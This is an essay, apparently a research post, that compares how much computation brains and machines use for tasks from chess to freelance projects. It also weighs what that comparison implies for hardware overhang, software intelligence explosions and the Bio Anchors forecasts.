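Even if Cannell is right about the energy of each operation, the brain may perform far more operations than a task requires. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and their brain uses 72,000 joules in that time. A computer needs roughly 10,000 comparisons. Even at ten instructions per comparison and 25 nanojoules per instruction, Sandberg's average for computers of the time, it uses 0.0025 joules. The brain uses about 30 million times as much energy, and making every synapse ten times as efficient would hardly change the comparison.

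Cannell accepts this for recent skills such as arithmetic, but he thinks the brain's methods are also efficient for tasks it evolved to do. As evidence, he points out that people recognise objects in very few steps, and that artificial networks trained on natural images learn features like those in the visual cortex.

Taking few steps in a row doesn't mean using few operations, though. A computer that had to find the sine of an angle in two steps would need an enormous table of stored answers, whereas one with 200 steps could calculate it with almost no memory. Because neurons are slow, brains may have had to evolve the equivalent of the table. The similarity between artificial networks and the visual cortex is better evidence, but those networks, like the cortex, process the whole image in parallel through a limited number of layers, so the similarity doesn't rule out a different method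 that uses less computation.

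## Is the gap consistent across abilities?

The gap between the computation that brains and machines use varies across playing chess, transcribing speech, seeing, walking and writing. Measuring it well for one ability therefore doesn't show how much less computation a machine needs for the others.

### The ratios side by side

The central ratios in the table below are based on an assumed 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain, and vary only with the share of the brain that does the task. The full range also includes values for the human brain's computation from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and the same factor of 100 in either direction for the bee and the fly.

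| Ability and machine | Share of the brain | Central ratio | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, engine searching 10 million positions | 1% to 100% | 2,000 to 2e5 | 20 to 2e7 |
| Speech, largest Moonshine v2 | 0.01% to 1% | 8 to 800 | 0.08 to 80,000 |
| Labelling pictures, EfficientNet-B2 | 0.003% to 1% | 3 to 1,000 | 0.03 to 1e5 |
| Finding and outlining objects and judging distance, three models | 1% to 10% | 0.2 to 2 | 0.002 to 200 |
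| Matching pictures, compared with a honeybee | 0.1% to 100% | 0.007 to 6 | 0.00007 to 600 |
| Walking, humanoid with cameras | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 1 to 1e5 |
| Walking, compared with a fly | whole nerve cord | 15 | 0.15 to 1,500 |
| Writing text, DeepSeek V3 | 1% to 100% | 2.7 to 270 | 0.027 to 27,000 |
| Freelance projects, Claude Fable 5 | 10% to 100% | 0.055 to 27 | 0.00055 to 2,700 |

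The honeybee ratios are based on an assumed half second per choice. The freelance ratios include failed attempts and cover a wide range of guesses about the model's size.

Among comparisons on the same task, only the chess engine's ratio stays above 1 across the full range of estimates. The humanoid's ratio falls to exactly 1 at the lowest estimates. The ratio for the human spinal circuits that control the legs also stays above 1 (100 to 1e6), but that comparison is with a blind four-legged robot, which has a different task.

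An error in the estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s would change all the human ratios by the same factor, so it can't explain why they differ. In the middle of its range of shares, the chess engine has a ratio of about 20,000 (200 to 2e6), while the three vision models together have a ratio of about 0.6 (0.006 to 60). These differ by a factor of about 30,000.

Protein structure is not in the table, because a protein folds without calculating anything. Including its large ratio would make the gap look bigger and more consistent for reasons unrelated to brains.

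### Drexler's petaflop machine

The most direct argument for a consistent gap is in chapter 40 of Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He asked whether a machine that performs 1e15 FLOP/s (one petaflop per second) has more capacity than a human brain. NVIDIA had introduced a machine almost that fast in 2017 for about $150,000.

He avoided converting spikes into FLOP. For each task, he estimated the share of the machine that a program needs to work at human speed, and the share of the brain's current activity that an equivalent task would need:

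capacity ratio = share of the brain ÷ share of the machine

For example, an image classifier that labels ten pictures a second uses about 1e10 FLOP/s, or 0.001% of the machine. Drexler supposed that the same work would take 1% of the visual cortex, and so about 0.1% of the brain. If so, the whole machine could label 100 times as many pictures per second as a whole brain devoted to the task.

| Task | Share of the machine | Share of the brain | Capacity ratio |
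|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling ten pictures a second | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Transcribing speech, Deep Speech 2 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

As a cross-check, Drexler used Hans Moravec's retina estimate, which implies that the machine has about 10 times the brain's capacity. He thought the ratio should be over 100, because most brain tissue is probably less active than a working retina. He concluded that the machine has about ten times the brain's capacity or more. Anyone who disagreed would have to believe that many substantial mental tasks each use an implausibly small share of the brain.

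This is a functional estimate, so it can't show whether the software is more efficient than the brain. A capacity ratio of 100 could mean that the brain performs 1e13 FLOP/s and the software is equally efficient, or that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s and the software needs a hundredth as much. The difference doesn't matter if the only question is whether a petaflop machine is big enough.

The agreement between tasks matters more, because each task's share of the brain is a guess and the conclusion is persuasive only if the tasks give similar ratios. They agree less when the method is applied to more abilities. Chess gives a capacity ratio of about 2,000 if it uses 1% of the brain. The three vision models use 6% of a petaflop machine, and the visual cortex is 1% to 10% of the brain, so their ratio is 0.2 to 2. If outside guesses about the size of Claude Mythos 5 are right, it uses 13% of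 the machine to write 50 tokens a second, so its ratio is at most 8, even counting the whole brain. Counting Deep Speech 2's computation from its layers also lowers Drexler's ratio for speech from 1,000 to 250.

### Specialists and generalists

Most of these machines do one task, while a brain has to be ready for thousands. Rohin Shah raised this objection to Eleni Shor's bee study and guessed that it changed the study's conclusion by a factor of about 50. An AI able to transform the economy would then need 20 times less computation than a human brain, rather than 1,000 times less. Such an AI might need less generality than a person, but Shah expected it to need a fairly broad understanding of the world. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gave a lower figure for generality, writing that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of a specialised one.

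One reply is that counting only a share of the brain already corrects for this. If only 0.1% of the brain counts towards transcribing speech, the comparison already leaves out the other 99.9%, and a further correction would count the same difference twice.

The reply is weaker for the bee, because Shor counted only a third of its brain. Another commenter on Shor's post argued that if bees had needed only this skill to survive, they would probably have evolved to do it with far fewer neurons. Shah's factor also matters much more for the corrected ratio of 2 (0.02 to 200) than for Shor's 1,000. It lowers the corrected ratio to 0.04 (0.0004 to 4), so the bee would probably be more efficient than the AI model.

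Language models now allow a more direct test, since they are generalists themselves. Their central ratios for freelance projects are at most 27, and below 1 on some assumptions. We would expect this if Shah's objection is right, although the models may also do poorly because they are new.

### Abilities that machines haven't matched

An ability has a ratio only once a machine has matched it or come close. When computers were slower, this guaranteed large ratios. By Moravec's figures, a personal computer in 1997 performed a little over 1e8 instructions a second. If a task took 0.1% of the brain's computation, or 1e12 FLOP/s, a program that did it at human speed on that computer would have had a ratio of at least about 10,000 (100 to 1e6). A less efficient program would have been too slow to include in a table like this one.

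Hardware no longer imposes that limit. A single Rubin chip can perform over ten times as many 8-bit operations per second as the central estimate for a whole brain. If an ability took a machine ten times as much computation as a brain uses, a laboratory could build that machine, and the table would include its ratio of 0.1.

But more hardware helps only where the right software exists. The best model that Guo and colleagues tested on everyday scenes did far worse than people, and longer reasoning helped only modestly. Nobody knows how much computation a model would need to match people, so we can't calculate a ratio for this ability. Leaving such abilities out of the comparison makes machines look more efficient than they are across everything brains do.

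Ratios also tend to rise after a machine first matches an ability. Deep Blue's ratio for chess was 130 (1.3 to 13,000) if Kasparov's whole brain is counted. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 experiment, found that a later engine, Stockfish 8, could reach Kasparov's rating at 68 million instructions a second, about the speed of a 1994 desktop processor. Over three minutes that is 1.2e10 instructions, which gives a ratio of 1.5e7 (1.5e5 to 1.5e9). The experimenter estimated the slowed-down engine's rating from games against older programs, not people.

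Speech recognition has improved in the same way, though by less, with Moonshine v2's ratio eight times Whisper Large's. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how long engineers have worked on each ability. They have been improving chess programs since the 1950s, while language models that can complete freelance projects are only a few years old.

### Corrections for a lower standard

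Many of the machines in the table don't fully match the animal. Speech recognisers struggle with several people talking across a room, for example, and running robots still crash into barriers.

We can adjust the comparison by counting the computation the machine would need to reach the higher standard. For image recognition, Carlsmith's middle allowance for this is a factor of 100. Under the central estimate for the brain, that is enough to remove the classifier's advantage if recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex.

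Chess needs no such correction because the engine in the table already plays at or above world-champion level. The corrections would therefore make the ratios less consistent, since the vision ratio would fall by a factor of 100 while the chess ratio stayed the same.

### How much of the brain does each task use?

A guess about how much of the brain a task uses can make almost any result fit a theory, as Moravec's guess about Kasparov's efficiency did. Drexler accepted that these shares are uncertain but argued that they have limits. He put the visual cortex at about 20% of the brain. Much of it extracts features such as edges and textures, as an image network does, so he thought it would be hard to defend a share above 10% or below 0.1% for that work. Those limits still differ by a factor of 100, which is also the gap between the central estimate of the brain's computation and either end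 of its range.

Moonshine v2 uses 1.2e10 FLOP/s, which is 0.0012% of the central estimate for the whole brain. Its advantage would disappear if the brain used that share or less of its computation to recognize speech. This seems unlikely, because the share equals the work of about 1.2 million average neurons, and the auditory cortex has around 100 million. But if the brain performs only 1e13 FLOP/s, the break-even point rises to 120 million neurons, more than the whole auditory cortex has. The speech result therefore depends more on the estimate for the whole brain than on the exact share used for speech.

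Brain scans can also narrow the guesses. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in July 2026 on a study of 772 people who read or listened to sentences and strings of nonsense words. Seventeen areas beyond the traditional language regions responded more strongly to the sentences. The report gives their volume as about 5% of the brain, while a preprint of the study, *The extended language network*, gives 1.2% for the extended network. With these shares, DeepSeek V3's ratio for writing text would be 3 to 14 (0.03 to 1,400) instead of 270.

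That is a much narrower range than most of the guesses in the table, but it may not be the right share. Scans show which areas respond selectively to language, while a person writing a report also has to remember facts and plan an argument. Neuroscientists also disagree about where the brain processes language. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025) rejects the idea that language occupies a small, fixed set of regions.

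### Moravec's paradox

One explanation for the uneven ratios is that machines save the most computation where evolution had the least time to improve the brain. This idea comes from Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do arithmetic and play board games easily but struggle to match a one-year-old's perception and movement. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec explained this by the age of the skills. Sight and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas he thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the modern example of language models, which can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

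Moravec was explaining how hard abilities are to program, but his reasoning extends to computation. Brains should be most wasteful at multiplication and chess, less wasteful at speech, and least wasteful at seeing and walking.

This order is right at the top, where multiplication has by far the highest ratio and chess comes next, but the rest fits badly. Walking is among the oldest abilities in the table, yet the humanoid's central ratios are higher than those for writing or freelance projects. Freelance projects, such as designing a ring or a building on a computer, are newer than chess but have some of the lowest ratios. Age can't explain the differences within vision either. Labelling a picture has a much higher central ratio than finding objects and judging their distance, though animals have needed to do both for a very long time.

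A defender of the theory could answer that robots haven't really matched animals at walking. If crossing any terrain took 100 times as much computation, the humanoid's ratio would fall to between 1 and 10 (0.01 to 1,000). Freelance design also depends on sight and common sense, which are old abilities. These points are reasonable, but they leave the theory with few firm predictions, because most new skills use old ones.

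Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tried to make the theory more precise by arguing that evolution heavily optimises a skill only if it is both old and very valuable for survival or reproduction. Basic communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when others of its species are not, which may be why computers exchange information so much faster than people. Erdil also proposed measuring how much evolution has optimised a skill by how much people differ in it after equal training. People differ little in heavily optimised skills, so a large gap between the median person and the best suggests that machines will automate the skill early.

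Chess fits this prediction well. Design doesn't if the prediction is read as being about computation, because designers vary enormously and the agents' ratios are low. But Erdil was forecasting which jobs AI would automate first, and he expected a lack of good training data to delay some of them.

Erdil also doubted that machines have a general advantage in computation. He estimated that the brain performs 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s and judged that frontier models already used at least as much computation. He concluded that where people still did better, the brain's algorithms had to be better. But DeepSeek V3, when generating 50 tokens a second, uses less than a twentieth of his lowest estimate for the brain. A model of the size people guess for Claude Mythos 5 would use an amount within his range.

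Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are necessarily easy for one and hard for the other. He adds that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, but stopped after object recognition improved sharply around 2012.

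Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a task is closed, with fixed rules and quick feedback, or open, like arguing a legal case. This fits the table somewhat better than age does. Multiplication and chess are completely closed and have the highest ratios, transcription has a fairly clear right answer, and freelance projects are open and near the bottom. But ranking the tasks by the years of engineering behind each machine would give much the same order.

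### A steady gap in energy

Paul Christiano found a more regular pattern in energy and mass, where inventions typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much as their natural counterparts. But by the central estimates, machines mostly need less computation than animals for walking and recognising objects, which suggests that engineers don't lag behind evolution by a fixed factor in everything.

Both findings can be true, because a chip may need more energy for each operation than the brain does. If speech recognition uses 0.1% of the brain's 20 watts, the brain spends 0.02 watts on it. At a V100's practical speed, Moonshine v2's arithmetic takes about 0.07 watts, three or four times as much as the brain uses for the task. At the peak 8-bit efficiency of a Rubin data centre, it takes less than 0.002 watts, about a twelfth of what the brain uses. Neither comparison depends on the brain's FLOP/s.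 The energy gap for this task therefore depends heavily on the generation of chip.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The age of the ability, closed rules and years of engineering would each lead us to expect a high ratio for chess, so more chess results won't show which matters most. Comparing the recognition of faces and printed letters would be a better test of age. People recognise both by sight, both have clear right answers, and engineers have worked on both for decades, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. Researchers could look for the smallest network that matches people on each task, including with blurred and partly hidden images. If age matters most, letters should have the larger ratio.

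Researchers could test whether closed rules matter by comparing two recent inventions, such as chess and contract negotiation, but they would first need a reliable way to score the negotiators.

The effect of engineering is easier to measure. *Measuring hardware overhang* suggests repeating its chess test for voice and image recognition. The test would take an old standard, such as the accuracy of the best speech recogniser of 2016, and measure how little computation each later program needs to reach it. If the computation needed falls as fast as it did in chess after Deep Blue, much of chess's lead may come from its early start.

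Studying flies could remove much of the guesswork about what share of a brain's computation each ability uses, because fly wiring diagrams show which neurons connect the eyes to the legs and wings. Researchers could choose twenty fly behaviours in advance, try to build the smallest controller for each, and publish the failures along with the ratios of the fly's computation to the controller's.

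## What the gap implies for hardware overhang and takeoff

If human-level AI needs no more computation than a brain, the computers to run it may already exist. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg discussed this possibility in a 2010 paper on what would happen if software held AI back for longer than hardware did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it hardware overhang in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

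*Measuring hardware overhang* gives another reason to expect an overhang. Creating a neural network takes far more computation than running it. xAI's Grok 4, for example, took about 5e26 FLOP to train. If training lasted 100 days, the hardware delivered about 6e19 FLOP/s. The same hardware could then run roughly 600,000 copies of a model with a trillion active parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second.

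### Installed computing power in brain equivalents

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had as much computing power as 15 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 can perform about 1e15 16-bit operations a second, which happens to be the central estimate for a human brain. The total is:

15 million chips × 1e15 FLOP/s = 1.5e22 FLOP/s

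Epoch AI, which compiled the figures, estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that it triples again in 2026.

| Estimate for one brain | Brain equivalents, January 2026 | Brain equivalents, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 1.5 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 15 million | 45 million |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 150,000 | 450,000 |

These numbers are for chips running at peak speed, and real programs often reach less than half of that. They also leave out phones, games consoles and ordinary PCs. Comparing by energy gives a larger number than the central estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the chips' power at more than 10 gigawatts, enough for 500 million brains at 20 watts each.

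The number of copies of an existing model we can run doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain. By arithmetic alone, 1.5e22 FLOP/s is enough for about 4 billion copies of DeepSeek V3, each writing 50 tokens a second, or about 120 million copies of a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, the size that outsiders guess for Claude Mythos 5. The world can therefore already run an enormous number of AI workers, and the limit is what each one can do.

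### Chess on old computers

Chess is the clearest case of an overhang that experiments have dated. *Measuring hardware overhang* dated it to 1994, when a desktop processor was fast enough for Stockfish 8 to match Kasparov. A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, by the same author, repeated the work with measured speeds instead of general processor ratings. Stockfish played a copy of itself that had half as much time, in a series of matches that kept halving the time to see how quickly the engine got worse. Each of the first four halvings lowered its rating by only 14 to 35 points, but the last lowered it by 335.

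This second experiment put the date at 1997. PC engines of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware. But the speeds that the author lists imply an even earlier date. At tournament pace, about three minutes a move, they give:

| Computer | Positions per second | Positions per move | Approximate rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
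| 386DX, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 180,000 | 3000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 1.1 million | 3200 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 23 million | 3300 |

Stockfish 8 needed to search about 80,000 positions per move to reach Kasparov's rating of about 2850. A PC from 1989 might therefore have been fast enough, which would extend the gap to 17 years. The author warns that results for very old machines are less certain, partly because of their limited memory.

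The ratings could also be too low, because games between versions of one engine exaggerate the differences in strength. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 13 was rated 631 points higher than Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests, but only 379 points higher on a list that compares many engines.

The same source separates the effects of hardware and software. Between 2013 and 2021, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well, so software improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The faster processor accounted for 30% to 50% of the gain in rating, and better software for the rest. In 2020 Johannes Fichte and colleagues found a similar balance for programs that solve logic puzzles. New programs on computers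 from around 2000 did slightly better than old programs on new computers.

Nobody could have used the chess overhang in 1989, however, because a 386 was far too slow for developing Stockfish, even though it may have been fast enough to run it. Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games on modern computers. A good 2021 processor runs the engine about 70,000 times as fast as a 386, so a day of testing would have taken a 386 almost 200 years.

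### The argument for a sudden takeoff

To get from an overhang to a sudden takeoff, one needs five premises:

1. Machines perform narrow abilities with less computation than a brain uses.
2. They will also need less for general ability.
3. The hardware is already installed.
4. The missing software will arrive abruptly.
5. Nothing else will limit progress after that.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be 33%. But they aren't independent. Discovering a very compact learning algorithm, for example, would make most of them more likely. Multiplying the probabilities also ignores other routes to a sudden takeoff, such as AI that quickly designs much better chips.

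### From narrow abilities to general ones

Programs that transcribe speech, label pictures or control a walking robot all use less than 1e13 FLOP/s, the lowest estimate of the whole brain's computation. But when each program is compared only with the share of the brain plausibly used for the same task, chess is the only clear case of a machine needing less.

A machine with general ability may need far more computation than one that does a single task. If a brain does a thousand tasks and a machine needs a thousandth of the brain's computation for each, a machine that does all of them at once needs as much computation as the brain, unless the tasks share machinery. A language model uses many of the same weights to draft a contract and to repair a program, so the requirements of its tasks don't simply add up. DeepSeek V3 can write text with less than a hundredth of the computation in the central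 brain estimate, but agents that have to finish whole projects lose most or all of this advantage.

In 2025, Steven Byrnes made the bolder prediction that human-level AI will come from a fairly simple learning algorithm that language models lack. He believes the cortex runs such an algorithm, because much the same circuitry there learns to see, speak and plan. He expects that once researchers find it, the path from unimpressive results to superhuman AI will be short and need only a modest amount of hardware.

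Nobody has found such an algorithm, and a simple one might work only with a lot of inherited structure around it. Language models keep taking over more kinds of work, which makes it less likely that something completely different will reach human level first. But Byrnes could still be right about what is possible. Someone could discover a compact algorithm after language models have become very capable, perhaps with their help.

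An overhang doesn't require machines to be more efficient than brains. The compute ratio affects how many copies of a human-level AI the hardware can run, but even if each copy needed ten times as much computation as a brain, the chips installed by January 2026 could still run 1.5 million (15,000 to 150 million).

### Hardware that is already busy

Companies already use the world's AI chips to serve customers, train models and run experiments, so whoever found the missing software would have to take computing power from those uses. But owners can switch a chip from one program to another in minutes. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a laboratory with a much better product could outbid other customers for the rest.

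A harder objection to answer is that new software may need a new kind of hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives the example of Leela Chess Zero, whose neural network needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach the same rating on a 1990s processor. Some older machines may not have been able to run the network at all. If human-level AI depends on a future type of chip or memory, old chips won't count towards the overhang.

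Creating human-level AI also requires enough hardware to train it. At peak speed, the chips installed by January 2026 could perform a human lifetime's computation, 1e24 FLOP, in about a minute (range: under a second to two hours). They would take about 200 billion years to perform evolution's 1e41 FLOP. Whether there is an overhang for creating human-level AI, and not only for running it, therefore depends mostly on how efficiently the AI can learn.

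### Whether the software will arrive abruptly

Chess software improved gradually, and so have the methods for training language models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient overall, which is a factor of about 1.9 per year.

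Collecting and filtering text is slow work that a single insight can't replace, so the result is limited evidence against an abrupt arrival. Patel and Han trained each model with at most 1e19 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, and scored the models on fairly easy questions. They also left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

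Gradual improvement can still have sudden effects. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes only 0.5% of such jobs. At 99% per step it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. Employers might ignore the agent for years as it improves, then adopt it very quickly. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which would make the change less sharp.

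### Computation for experiments

Even if the software arrives and thousands of AI researchers begin to improve it, they would still have to test their ideas, and testing training methods takes a lot of computation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed amount of hardware.

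Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs. Applied to AI research, with both inputs equally important, it is:

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Today's labour and compute are both set to 1, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is −0.4, even unlimited labour raises output only 5.7-fold, because half of the sum depends on compute and doesn't change. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 32-fold, and at 0 there is no limit. A small change in ρ therefore makes the difference between a moderate acceleration and a drastic one, and nobody has measured ρ well for AI research.

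The formula can also mislead. It would give the same limit of 5.7 for a company with OpenAI's chips and a single slow researcher, although such a company would obviously gain far more from hiring people. Forethought tentatively concludes that compute would limit a software explosion mainly in its late stages. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments and run them on smaller models, and more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs.

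Digital researchers also use computation that experiments could have used. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that a laboratory should run no copies of a digital researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best human's, because its human researchers already have enough good ideas to use all the available chips. This argument seems too strong, because researchers do more than come up with ideas. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Its agents did well at routine work such as monitoring training runs, even though their ideas were presumably no better than those of its human researchers.

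Data could be another limit, because AI has relied on rapidly growing collections of text, which can't keep growing at the same rate. Forethought replies that software progress consists of getting the same ability from less computation and less data, so an explosion wouldn't need ever more data. Patel and Han's result makes this reply less convincing, since most of the efficiency they measured came from better data. However, AI could probably do much of the work of choosing and cleaning data.

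In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden try to quantify the whole process. Their key quantity is how much software efficiency improves each time total research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. They give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. These estimates cover what happens after AI can do all AI research, so they don't depend on how suddenly it gains that ability.

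### Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually known as Bio Anchors, uses comparisons with the brain to predict the year when somebody can afford to train a transformative model. She estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected how quickly software would become more efficient, computation would become cheaper and companies would increase their spending.

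Lifetime learning and evolution provided two of her estimates for the training. She gave more weight to estimates based on a neural network that uses about 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times the central estimate for a brain. In simplified form:

training FLOP = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per example × number of examples

With 1e13 examples of one second each, training takes 1e29 FLOP. If the model has to work for a day before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, each example lasts about 1e5 seconds and training takes 1e34 FLOP. Cotra combined the estimates into a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

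Eleni Shor entered the honeybee result into this model. If machines need only a thousandth of the brain's computation, a transformative model would use 1e12 FLOP/s (1e10 to 1e14) instead of Cotra's 1e16. A smaller model also needs fewer training examples, so training computation falls by more than a factor of 10,000. The median forecast for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2035, but Shor advised moving it only to 2045 because the comparison was so uncertain.

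The corrected honeybee ratio of 2 (0.02 to 200) would put the model at 5e14 FLOP/s. If each factor of ten moves the date by the same number of years, the median would be about 2045, the same date that Shor's advice implies, but for a different reason. Rohin Shah's correction for the bee's greater generality would raise that figure to 2.5e16 FLOP/s, slightly more than Cotra assumed, and leave the forecast close to 2050. The bee study gives little reason to change the date.

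### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Moravec had made a similar forecast in 1988, for 2010 to 2020, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra was repeating the mistake with larger numbers. In his view, someone could know how much computation will be available without knowing what researchers will be able to do with it.

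He expected human-level AI to come from a method that Cotra's calculation didn't describe. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. He also pointed out that her median was 30 years away, the same interval that an old joke gives for all AI forecasts.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra made her estimate, replied that it was better understood as a rough upper bound. If brute-force training would succeed by a certain date, a better method could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply in his essay, arguing that the bound holds only if brute-force training works at all, which he doubted. Karnofsky thought that a design not far from GPT's probably could work. He also considered Moravec's forecast impressive for 1988, when most people would have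 dismissed the idea.

### How the forecast held up

Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computation would keep making AI better, and he considers her projections of spending and hardware prices fairly accurate. Her worst error was underestimating how fast software would improve. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to train one to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months. She expected slower progress on broader abilities, so she assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 200%.

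Together with smaller errors, this meant that the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold implied by Cotra's assumptions. Over six years, that is growth by a factor of 1.5 million instead of 2,000. Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research, which gave a median of 2043. When John Crox replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's, the median became 2030.

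Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky had allowed for either deep learning succeeding early or researchers finding something better, and that so far the first has happened. Some readers disagreed, because they regard reasoning models, which use much more computation while answering, as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. His expectation that GPT-style networks would soon level off has not held up well, though today's models differ from GPT-3 in many ways.

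Alexander later shared another criticism from David Schneider-Joseph in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machines were about 300 times less efficient than the brain (with a range of 30 to 3,000), based partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide very little evidence about the software of 2020. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, it closes a 300-fold gap in about five years.

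### The pace of progress in 2026

Falling costs are the best evidence that people use up an overhang gradually. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Part of this drop comes from cheaper hardware, and part may come from developers training newer models on questions similar to those in old tests. But even if better software cuts the cost only threefold a year, the same chips can run three times as many copies of an equally capable AI as they could a year earlier. A new ability is usually expensive at first, which limits how many copies anyone can run.

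OpenAI's training record looks much more like a jump. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the perplexity that the company's models had before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 4, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, after February 2026.

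A commenter called gw offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its hardware kept growing. When it solved the problem, it could apply the improvements and the added hardware all at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or about 16-fold over the two years. If gw is right, OpenAI built up its own overhang and used it within months. In the meantime, the company needed the chips for customers and other research, so they weren't idle.

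Better prediction doesn't translate directly into greater ability. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Broader measures of ability have no matching break in 2026. METR's researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

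Those broader measures did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster later that year. In another Epoch AI analysis, one of four measures did not accelerate. That measure comes from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

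The blogger nostalgebraist found, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, possibly when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, so the two changes don't add up to a fourfold acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks Anthropic's record fits a single jump with its Mythos models, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. Either way, companies seem to use up an overhang in jumps when they master a new method. Because they do so at different times, progress looks smoother across the industry than at any one company.

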